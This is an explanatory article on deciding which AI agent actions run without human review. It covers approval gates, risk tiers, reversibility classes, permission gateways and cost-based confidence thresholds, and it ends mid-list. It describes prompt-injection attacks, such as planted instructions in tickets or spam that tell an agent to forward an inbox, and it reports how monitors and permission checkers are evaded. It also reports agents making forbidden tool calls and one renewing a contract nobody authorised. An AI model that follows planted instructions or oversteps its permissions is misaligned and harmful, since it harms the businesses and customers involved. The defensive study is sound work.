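# When engineers let language models act without human review

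## What does it mean for a language model to act without review?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. In a chat window, a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using software tools, so some of its output directly runs commands, changes files or moves money. Engineers call each of these actions a tool call. Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026 for *Agents on a leash* (2026), and 59% said they used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey.

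A company that deploys an agent has to decide which tool calls can run automatically and which ones a person must review first. That decision is partly separate from how good the model is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports the view of Feng and colleagues that a designer can set *autonomy* independently of capability. For example, a company could require a person to approve every action by a very capable model, yet let a weak one use a customer database freely.

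### A refund, step by step

For example, a customer might write to an online shop's support agent that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the order, checks the case against the refund policy, requests a $40 refund through the payment system and emails the customer. DBOS, a software company, publishes a similar demonstration agent. When an order exceeds a set cost, the program emails the refund request to an administrator, who approves or rejects it.

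That cost threshold is one of several possible checks. The ticket comes from a stranger and may contain instructions aimed at the model, so a filter can screen it before the agent reads it. When the agent looks up the order, access permissions can give it read-only access to this customer's orders. Before the agent sends a refund request, a second model can compare the proposed refund with the written policy.

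The refund call is the natural place for an approval gate, a point where an action stops until a person, a rule or another model allows it. *Set up two-party approvals*, by the payments company Stripe, describes gates that either pause a refund for a reviewer or reject it. A business can trigger them by amount, by who is acting (including access keys tagged as an agent's) or by the number of requests in a given period. Counting requests helps because an agent that wrongly refunds $40 five hundred times has lost the shop $20,000 without crossing a $100 limit on any single refund.

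After the refund, someone can find the mistake in a log, and the shop may be able to recover the money, but nobody can unsend the email.

Most of these checks are outside the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent as having four layers: the model, the harness (the program that runs the model and passes on its tool calls), the tools, and the environment. A well-trained model can still do harm through a tool with too many permissions, so a company that chooses a better model still has to decide what humans should review.

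### Forms of review

The strictest arrangement requires a reviewer to approve each action, such as a refund, before the agent takes it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that each request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the history so far. It also recommends a timeout, after which an unanswered request goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions.

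Reviewers make fewer decisions when they approve a whole plan instead of each step. The reviewer reads the intended steps once (look up the kettle order, refund $40, send an apology), and the agent carries them out. But the reviewer approves the plan before anyone has opened the order record. If the record shows that the shop already refunded the kettle last week, the plan is wrong, and the review protects the shop only if the agent stops to report the problem.

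With a delay, an action goes ahead unless someone cancels it, whereas an approval gate blocks it until someone approves. The refund might wait in a queue for an hour, for example, and then go out. The delay offers no protection if nobody watches the queue. Notification is a weaker safeguard, because the action takes effect at once and a person is only told about it. AWS uses notification for medium-risk actions, a tier between those that run on their own and those that need approval. Webex's contact-centre software can require an employee to review the details and click to approve, or it can let the assistant complete the action and then notify the employee.

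Review after the fact can cover every action or only a sample. A supervisor who reads fifty random refunds each Friday can estimate how often bad ones occur, but will not stop any particular bad one. That estimate is useful if the shop can absorb or reverse a week's mistakes. The sample has to be random, because reading only the cases that an automated filter flagged does not show what the filter missed.

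The last possibility is no review at all, where the shop learns of an error when a customer complains.

People mix these forms. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 69% interrupted or redirected an agent while it worked, 52% checked the result at the end and 51% set limits in advance. 31% reviewed changes step by step, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

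### Checks without a person

When engineers say that an agent acts "without review", they usually mean that no person checks the action beforehand. There is generally still an automated check. It may be a fixed rule, such as Stripe's amount limit, or a suite of software tests, on which much of the case for merging code without a reviewer depends. It may also be another model. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes how several coding agents now offer an automatic mode, in which a separate permission checker, typically a language model, compares each proposed action with the user's request and allows or blocks it. The safety of this mode depends on how well the checker tells authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

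The companies that build the most advanced models have gone furthest in letting them act without review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that people at these companies review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. These estimates rest on figures the companies chose to publish, each using its own measure. Even so, the rates are so low that "a human reviews the agent's work" is a poor description of what happens at these companies.

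The label can also mislead in the other direction, when a workflow includes a person who approves everything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. It asks firms for evidence of how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice materially wrong proposals that testers plant in the queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a reviewer may provide no check because they see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to verify the work, or lack the authority to stop it.

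### Two kinds of error

Any check, human or automatic, can fail by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). The miss rate is the share of *harmful* actions that the check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of *harmless* actions that it blocks, so the two rates have different denominators.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds and 20 of them are wrong. A check with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5% stops 18 of the 20 and lets 2 through. It also stops 49 of the 980 correct refunds. Of the 67 refunds it stops, nearly three in four are correct. A reviewer going through them will mostly click "approve", even though the check is fairly good.

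Making the check stricter usually trades one error for the other. Fewer bad refunds get out, more customers wait, and coverage falls (coverage is the share of cases the system handles without escalation, that is, without handing the decision to a person). Where to set the balance depends on what each error costs, and a rough sum shows what a company needs to know. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *H* the harm if it goes through, *d* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches (one minus the miss rate), and *c* the cost of the review, including delay and false alarms. Review is worth its cost when

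*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

If a refund has a 2% chance of being wrong, a wrong refund costs the shop the full amount, and a reviewer catches 90% of errors, then reviewing a $40 refund saves 72 cents on average. If the review costs $2 of staff time, the shop loses money on it. Reviewing a $400 refund saves $7.20, which is more than the review costs. The break-even point is about $111, so a dollar threshold like Stripe's can be read as a crude version of this calculation.

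The criteria that companies use fall into four families, and each concerns a term in the inequality:

- **Consequence** is about *H*: how much an action can damage, whether anyone can undo it, and how many systems, records or people it can affect (its blast radius).
- **Confidence** is an estimate of *p* for the case at hand. A system with a confidence threshold must escalate, or abstain from acting, when the estimated probability of being right falls below a set level.
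- **Quality of the available reviewer** is about *d* and *c*. A reviewer who catches almost nothing adds cost and little else, however dangerous the action.
- **Track record** is an estimate of *p* from past cases of the same sort.

Published guidance emphasises different factors from this list. AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility alone. The Singapore Consensus starts with risk, reversibility and sensitivity, then adds track record, so that approval requirements loosen as an agent demonstrates reliability. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts judge the system's answers on pilot tasks, and the organisation uses those judgments to calibrate a rule for releasing later answers unread. In the practitioner's essay *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) gives most weight to verification, arguing that a payment-system change that has strong tests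 and can be cleanly reversed can justify more autonomy than automated documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

The result is only as reliable as its inputs. The harm from a leaked medical record is hard to quantify, and *p* may rise sharply when someone tries to deceive the agent.

### How much autonomy companies grant

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), the most recent survey, questioned 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. It found that 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% restricted what the agent could reach and 50% added human review for high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited what the agent did, so the rest have little record to review afterwards. Asked when an agent should stop and check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, where the concern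 is consequence, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions, where it is confidence.

Survey respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in eleven development activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation is unexplained, and some of it could reflect rules against particular commands, which ratings of broad activities can miss. Still, the developer seems to matter much more than the type of work. In addition, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The sample was not representative, and all of the data are self-reported.

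Stack Overflow's larger spring survey found similar formal limits, with 60% of respondents blocking agents from making unapproved system changes and 63% rarely or never letting agents run entirely on autopilot.

Both surveys mostly describe people supervising an agent at their own desks. The fullest evidence on systems that a company has built and deployed to employees or customers is older. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues from Berkeley, Intesa Sanpaolo, IBM and other institutions collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents and kept the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams. The work ran from April to November 2025 and covered 26 fields, most commonly technology, finance and corporate services.

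Most of these systems had limited autonomy. Of the 60 systems with reported step counts, 68% carried out ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% carried out fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepared insurance approvals for clinicians always handled coverage lookup, medical necessity and risk identification in that order, and could make choices only within each step. Only one team allowed open-ended exploration, and it used a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach.

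Only 31 respondents said how their teams check outputs. Of these, 74% relied on people, 52% on a model acting as judge and 42% on rules, with many using more than one method. The question covered evaluation during development as well as in live use, so the 74% is not the share of systems in which a person must approve outputs before they take effect. In the interviews, which are more informative here, every team that used a model as judge also used human review. The judge scored its confidence in each output, outputs that scored below a threshold went to experts, and the experts also read a random sample of those that scored high. Other teams instead removed the system's ability to do harm. One agent, for instance, could diagnose faults and file reports but could not change the live system.

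Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and events, and their step counts are probably out of date because agents have become far more capable since 2025. Usage records don't rely on self-report, but they can be incomplete. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public interface. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, though Anthropic could not see what checks customers ran further downstream. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, looked irreversible.

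## Which actions are exempted because of what they can damage?

The most common way to decide which actions an agent may take alone is to sort them by the harm they could do. This works even if nobody knows how reliable the model is. Suppose a wrong internal note on an order costs the shop $1 to correct, while reviewing a note costs $2 and catches 90% of errors. Even if every note were wrong, review would save only 90 cents per note, so the shop can exempt notes from review before the agent has handled any tickets.

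Harm is hard to measure directly, so companies use features of an action that they can observe in advance.

### Tests of consequence

The simplest test is whether an action only reads information or also changes something. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own engineers run its coding agent, Codex, and its published rules let the agent view pull requests (proposed code changes) and inspect running servers without approval. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's developer label it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or able to reach outside systems. An unlabelled tool is assumed to make destructive changes and reach outside systems. But the labels are only hints, and software must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

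Reading can still do harm. An agent that opens a medical record has changed nothing, but the contents are now in the text the model works from, and the agent could send them out in an email or a web request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a company cannot always undo a disclosure.

It is easy to misjudge whether an action can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen the change or acted on it. If the refund agent changes a delivery address, it can restore the old one from the order history until the warehouse ships the parcel. After that, it can still correct the record, but the parcel will already be on its way to the wrong address.

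Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | Meaning | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside changes | Act alone |
| Restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable state at a known cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
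| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi applied these classes to 536 real tools and labelled 62% as having no effect and about 21% as irreversible. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of tool calls irreversible. The methods differ, but much of the gap is probably because Waghmare and Sufi counted the tools available, while Anthropic counted how often agents used them. Waghmare and Sufi's labels are also drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, 75 stayed in the same class, 67 moved to a more serious one and six moved to a milder one.

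How much damage an action can do depends on the limits around it as well as on the action itself. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends working out the *maximum completed effect*, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. If a shop's agent can refund up to $500 at a time, with no limit on the number of refunds, its maximum completed effect is the loss of the shop's entire balance.

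Financial cost is the easiest consequence to limit with a rule, but an action that costs little can create a large obligation. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract.

Another test is whether an action reaches people outside the organisation, because staff can usually correct an internal record but cannot recall a message once it reaches customers or the public. Internal errors can still spread. Evoke Security's *AI Security Risks* describes an incident at Meta in which an engineer followed an agent's bad advice, assuming a qualified colleague had written it. This exposed company and user data to unauthorised employees for two hours, although Meta confirmed that none of them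 had accessed it.

How soon someone would notice an error also matters. A customer who receives too small a refund will probably complain within days, but one who receives too much may never mention it. The shop could recover the money only if it found the mistake. OpenAI's enterprise guide includes hard-to-detect outcomes in its list of things a company should assess.

### Three published schemes

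Under AWS's tiers, an agent acts alone only when an action is low-risk and reversible. It notifies an operator of medium-risk actions and needs approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. Even a trivial action that nobody can undo, such as sending a routine email, therefore needs approval. IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, similarly recommends human approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions" in its framework for agents.

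OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, from April 2025, advises developers to rate each tool's risk as low, medium or high according to whether it reads or writes data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger an automated check or pass the decision to a person. OpenAI leaves each company to decide what a medium rating means.

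OpenAI names cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments as examples of actions that need human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The potential damage therefore determines which actions need oversight at first, and engineers can relax the requirement once the agent has a good track record. OpenAI also recommends that the agent hand over to a person after too many failed attempts, such as repeatedly failing to understand a customer, however minor the action.

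Meta's scheme concerns combinations of abilities. It is a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session without supervision:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

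The most damaging attacks are possible only when a model reads untrusted input, has access to private data and can take action. Meta's example is an email assistant that opens a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. A developer can block the attack by accepting mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data out of the assistant's reach, or having a person check drafts to unfamiliar recipients. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

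To compare the schemes, suppose that the refund agent can take eight actions. The companies do not rate these exact actions, so the placements below are interpretations of their criteria, and a shop could justify moving one or two of them. The Rule of Two has two columns because the result depends on what the agent has read. In a ticket session, the agent starts from a customer's message, while in a warehouse session it starts from a staff member's scan of a returned kettle and reads nothing written by outsiders.

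| Action | AWS | OpenAI guide | Rule of Two, ticket session | Rule of Two, warehouse session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's message | Alone | Low | Alone | Would make it a ticket session |
| Look up this customer's order | Alone | Low | Alone | Alone |
| Search all customers' orders | Notify | Medium | Alone | Alone |
| Add an internal note | Alone | Low | Supervised | Alone |
| Refund $40 | Notify | Medium | Supervised | Alone |
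| Refund $900 | Approve | High | Supervised | Alone |
| Cancel an unshipped order | Notify | High | Supervised | Alone |
| Email the customer | Approve | High | Supervised | Alone |

AWS and OpenAI mostly agree on which actions need human review. They differ on cancelling an order, which OpenAI specifically names as needing oversight even though staff can re-enter the order. Read literally, both schemes also require a person to approve every email, including a standard confirmation. A shop could reasonably exempt emails that use fixed templates, since the agent would not choose the words.

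The Rule of Two gives very different results from the other schemes. Reading the customer's message is among the mildest actions under those schemes, but under the Rule of Two, an agent that has read it needs supervision even to add a note. In a warehouse session, the same rule would let the agent refund $900 without supervision.

Meta does not recommend unsupervised $900 refunds, and it states that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. In the inequality for when review is worthwhile, AWS and OpenAI focus on *H*, the harm if an action is wrong, while Meta identifies sessions in which an attacker could sharply raise *p*, the chance that it is wrong. A refund agent needs both kinds of rule. Supervision does not have to mean that a person reads every request. If the payment software returns money only to the original card, and never more than the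 customer paid, an attacker gains much less from a planted instruction.

### What such rules catch and what they cost

Waghmare and Sufi compared several rules on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, in two sets of simulated tasks. Some runs contained planted attacks, and the researchers could identify the action involved in 29 successful attacks. They counted the actions each rule would have paused.

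| Rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Pause writes, and outbound calls after the agent has read data | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule caught 11 extra attacks, all involving web requests, which a simple rule counts as reading. But an agent that chooses the address for a web request can send out private data by writing it into the address. Twenty-nine cases from one model are too few to give a general detection rate, and a real pause might have changed what the agent did next. Still, the high-severity rule missed 20 of the 29, and tracking what the agent had read required only nine more pauses than stopping every write. These results support Meta's emphasis on combinations.

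A strict rule about reversibility can also prevent an agent from doing its job. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a way to undo each proposed action before allowing it. A person first lists the known remedies and gives each a confidence weight *w*. A step with an exact inverse scores *w*, a step with a partial remedy scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), and an irreversible step scores 0. The loss represents what the remedy cannot restore, such as a cancellation fee. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate refuses any sequence that scores below 0.80. If one step has a *w* of 1 and a loss of 0.3, it scores 0.7 and the agent cannot proceed.

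Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models acting as airline, retail and telecoms service agents. The gate raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five of the six retail agents did worse. The two strongest retail agents each lost more than 0.2, and one fell from 0.46 to 0.21. This may be because retail customers often want things that are hard to undo. The scores do not measure prevented harm. The gate also refused actions outright, so asking a person instead might preserve more of the useful work.

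### Permissions and instructions

A company still has to enforce its tiers. It could write them into the prompt, for example by telling the agent never to refund more than $500 without approval. The model may usually comply, but it can misread a case or follow a planted message. OpenAI warns in its enterprise guide that "instructions alone are a weak defense."

Models also vary widely in how well they restrain themselves. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models with simulated tools and neutral prompts. Depending on the model, they avoided every forbidden tool call in 21% to 80% of runs. Much of that variation came from how often they used tools at all. In runs with at least one tool call, they avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. That lower range excludes runs in which a model declined to act, but an agent that never uses its tools is of little use to a company.

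Separate software enforces an agent's permissions, so they hold whatever the model decides. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives the example of a rule that lets a refund agent process refunds under $500. The agent sends its request to a gateway, a program between the agent and the payment tool. The gateway checks who is asking, which tool they want to use and the amount. It refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule forbidding an action overrides one permitting it. If a customer persuaded the model to attempt a $900 refund, the gateway would block the request before it reached the payment tool.

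Separate credentials limit what the agent can reach. An agent with read-only access to the order database cannot delete an order, however it interprets a ticket. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work only for a particular task and resource. It also warns that stopping an agent might not cancel a credential it has already passed to another service, so a company needs to be able to stop the agent and cancel the credential.

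Sandboxes apply the same principle to files and networks. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes what Codex can do from when it must ask. By default, Codex can edit files in the project folder but cannot use the network or change the folder's version history. It must ask before editing files elsewhere or going online, although users can have a model review some of these requests. OpenAI recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, presumably because there would be no history to restore. Within OpenAI, administrators set limits that employees cannot override.

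These controls can enforce only what someone can express as a rule. A gateway can check that a refund is below $500, but not whether the kettle was broken. The rules also need maintenance, because an update may add a write function to a read-only tool. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* treats giving an agent more autonomy or a new category of tools as a high-risk change that a technical lead and a business owner must both approve.

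### Harmless steps that add up

A limit on each refund does not limit the total. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes the general problem that separately authorised tool calls can combine to give an agent more power than any single policy was meant to allow. *AgentHazard* (2026) collects 2,653 test cases in which every step looks legitimate but the sequence does harm. *Mind the GAP* cites an earlier experiment in which attacks made of individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions cannot measure such cases, because Anthropic had to judge each call in isolation.

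One remedy is a rule that takes earlier calls into account. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that adds up an agent's transfers over five minutes and blocks any that would bring the total to 3,000. The agent can make two transfers of 1,000 but not a third. Another rule allows a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up earlier in the session, so it cannot send money to an account number it has made up.

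However, AWS warns that these totals apply to a single session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so anyone who controls that identifier can start a new session and reset the count. OpenAI advises placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Here, that would mean a cap in the payment system itself, which can cover every session.

### Commands that depend on context

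The same command can be safe or harmful depending on its options. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes it. In one of Codex's stricter modes, some commands for the version-control program Git need approval because their options can write output or override settings.

Waghmare and Sufi compared the Model Context Protocol's labels for 481 tools with their own draft ratings and found differences in 118. In 20 cases, the labels would have let a tool run where their ratings required approval, and in 41 cases the labels would have required approval where their ratings did not. The AI assistant in their review made a similar error when it suggested that a browser search tool had no effect, missing an option that saves the results to a file.

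Sometimes the agent cannot see the fact it needs to choose the right action. If the payment system stops responding during a refund request, the money may or may not have gone out. Repeating the request is correct if the money has not gone out, but pays the customer twice if it has. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) argues that extra reasoning cannot guarantee the right choice when both situations look identical to the agent. In its experiments, explicit descriptions of tool behavior reduced duplicate and unsafe external actions. The shop could also give each refund a reference number and have the payment system ignore repeated requests with the same number.

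### Actions wrongly believed reversible

An undo command can fail, and even when it works, it can destroy something else. In one set of tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and then a colleague edited the same file. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but erased the colleague's work every time. A tool that merged the versions preserved the colleague's changes when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's. If both edits affected the same line, the tool left the file unchanged so that someone could resolve the conflict.

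Other recovery methods failed in less obvious ways. A database tool made its changes permanent before returning a result, so ROLLBACK, the standard command for cancelling unfinished changes, could not undo them. The researchers could restore the data only because they had saved the old values. With Git, undoing a commit made partway through a merge brought back the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three browsers.

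Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so their results don't show how often undo fails in practice. They had to run each recovery to find the problem, because reading the tool's description would not have been enough. A company that wants to exempt an action from review because it is reversible should test the undo with the agent's own permissions, after someone else has made further changes.

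## How confident must a model be before it acts?

The earlier inequality for when review is worth its cost also shows how sure a model must be before it acts alone. Let *q* be the model's probability of being right, *c_l* the cost of escalating a case and *c_w* the cost of an unreviewed error. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, escalating is worthwhile when (1 − *q*) × *c_w* > *c_l*, so the model should act only when

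*q* ≥ 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*

If a review costs $4 and an error costs $200, the confidence threshold for acting without review is 1 − 4/200, or 98%. A model that is 95% sure should escalate, because errors would cost $10 on average, more than the $4 review. At 99% it should act, since the expected loss is only $2.

Chow's rule for when a system should withhold an answer is much older than language models. Chow set it out for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the first derivation to a 1957 paper by Chow. Researchers call the ability to withhold an answer the *reject option*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in its modern form, with a penalty of 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection. The system rejects a case when its most probable answer has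 a probability of 1 − *c* or less.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a language model that either carries out its own decision or hands it to a person. The paper proves that 1 − *c_l*/*c_w* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if the model is calibrated (its stated confidence matches its accuracy). It also proves that a constant bias in either direction raises the cost. For example, a model that is always three points overconfident reports 98% when it is right 95% of the time, so a 98% cutoff works like a 95% one. Cases the shop should have reviewed for $4 then cost it up to $10 each on average. In the paper's experiments, models differed widely in how readily they escalated, so a company cannot assume that a model applies the formula by default.

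Estimating the costs takes some guesswork. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did so for content moderation at Zefr, a company that screens online content. They calculated the cost of review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly pay, and the cost of an error by projecting the revenue lost when customers leave over undetected mistakes. They put the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, which gives a threshold of 36% under the formula. However, when they tried cutoffs from 35% to 70% on held-out cases, the best was consistently near 50%. Part of the gap may come from their cost function, which double-counts the benefit of catching an error and so favours review.

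The cost of escalation also rises with the reviewers' workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a queue in which each new case delays later ones, so the best threshold falls as the backlog grows. If delays raised the true cost of a review from $4 to $20, the threshold for a $200 error would drop from 98% to 90%. The shop would then let more errors through at its busiest times, so it might prefer to pause the agent or add reviewers.

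### When the reviewer misses errors

Real reviewers miss some errors. If a reviewer catches only a share *r* of them, the threshold becomes

*q* ≥ 1 − *c_l*/(*r* × *c_w*)

This extension is our own calculation from the same inequality. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, a rate researchers have measured in human approvers, the threshold in the $4 and $200 example falls from 98% to about 85%.

The threshold is lower because the reviewer misses many errors, not because the action is safe. At 85% confidence, the shop loses an average of about $29 per action with or without the review. A reviewer who caught every error would reduce that loss to $4, the cost of the review.

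If the reviewer caught less than 2% of errors, the threshold would fall below zero and review would never pay for itself. Even then, the formula would not justify letting the agent act on a guess, because it compares only acting alone with acting after this particular review. The shop could also find a better check or decline the request. If declining cost it $10 in goodwill, then at 85% confidence declining would be cheaper than acting with or without the review.

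Published versions of the formula treat the reviewer's mistakes differently. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) assumes that a fixed share of the entries software reads from invoices and bank statements remain wrong after review. The threshold is then one minus that share, minus the cost ratio. If 1% of entries remained wrong, the threshold in the example would be 97%. This assumption suits a reviewer who reads the invoice afresh, because that reviewer's mistakes have little to do with the software's. A catch rate better describes a reviewer who looks over a proposed answer for faults.

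Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested escalation rules on a conventional machine-learning system that uses weather and river data to estimate whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They show that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model *on the escalated cases*. In their data, a reviewer had to be right on about 93% of those cases to break even, so one who was right on 90% would have made the results worse.

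### Why one cutoff cannot serve every action

The formula gives a different threshold for each cost of error. The table is based on the assumption that a review costs $4 and that reviewers catch all, half or 13.6% of errors.

| Cost of an error | Catches all | Catches half | Catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (a wrong internal note) | Never review | Never review | Never review |
| $40 | 90% | 80% | 26% |
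| $200 | 98% | 96% | 85% |
| $900 | 99.6% | 99.1% | 96.7% |

A single cutoff can be too strict for small refunds and too lax for large ones. Suppose the shop used a cutoff of 98% and had perfect reviewers. If the agent was 95% sure of a $40 refund, the shop would spend $4 on a review to avoid an expected loss of $2. If the agent was 98.5% sure of a $900 refund, the agent would issue it without review, at an expected loss of $13.50.

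The threshold can depend on which answer the model gives. In the main scenario that Yu and colleagues tested, missing a dangerously warm day cost 100 times as much as a review, while a false alarm cost three times as much as a review. With a perfect reviewer, the best rule accepted a prediction of "safe" only if the chance of error was at most 1%, but accepted "too warm" if it was at most 33%. A refund agent faces a similar imbalance if wrongly refusing a refund loses a customer and wrongly granting one loses $40.

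A tolerance of 1% is hard to apply because the model has to distinguish between very small risks. Yu and colleagues trained a separate estimator of the chance of error, using several signals and 1,195 past cases. It ranked the errors slightly better than the original model's confidence did, but it sent more days to review. Its total cost was 0.567 units a day, where one unit is the cost of a review, against 0.416 for Chow's simple rule. A company comparing confidence scores should therefore measure the cost of the resulting decisions as well as how well the scores rank errors.

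Costs also matter when reviewers have time for only some of the escalated cases. A $40 refund with a 20% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $8, while a $900 refund with a 2% chance has an expected loss of $18. A reviewer with time to check only one should check the $900 refund, even though the agent is more confident about it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about the error. If a refund depends on whether a kettle was broken and the reviewer has no way to find out, even a very doubtful case may not be worth their time.

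### Coverage and error rate

Raising the threshold reduces coverage, but it should also reduce the error rate among the cases the agent still handles alone. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system is useless in practice if it answers nearly everything but does so badly, or if it is accurate but almost never answers.

Suppose the shop has checked 1,000 past decisions, in which each error costs $200, and sorted them by the agent's confidence. The agent was at least 99% confident in 500 of them and got 2 wrong. It made 8 errors in the 250 cases between 95% and 99%, 11 in the 150 cases between 90% and 95%, and 25 in the 100 cases below 90%. The table shows the results of each possible cutoff if a review costs $4.

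| Act alone at or above | Coverage | Error rate when acting alone | Total cost, perfect reviewer | Total cost, reviewer who catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 0.4% | $2,400 | $10,003 |
| 95% | 75% | 1.3% | $3,000 | $9,221 |
| 90% | 90% | 2.3% | $4,600 | $8,920 |
| No cutoff | 100% | 4.6% | $9,200 | $9,200 |

With a perfect reviewer, the shop should send half its cases to review. With the poor reviewer, the cheapest cutoff is 90%. The shop then spends nearly four times as much, and review saves it only $280 over no review. Improving the reviewer would help much more here than choosing a better threshold.

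In this example, a higher cutoff always gives a lower error rate, but that depends on the confidence scores being informative. Lonkar notes that raising the cutoff can never increase coverage, but it can raise or lower the error rate. If the agent misread one supplier's invoices and was 99% sure every time, a higher cutoff would remove good decisions and keep the bad ones.

### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

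Some companies cannot put a dollar value on an error but know what error rate they would tolerate. They can choose the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the error rate under that limit, so the model acts on as many cases as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this as an alternative to Chow's approach when the cost of rejection is hard to define.

A threshold that kept errors under the limit in past cases may have done so by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that allows for this. They worked with language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer, and counted a judgment as an error if it disagreed with the human label. Their method starts with about 500 cases that people have labelled:

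1. Choose an error limit, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance that the method fails, such as 10%.
2. Begin with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count the cases above it and the errors among them.
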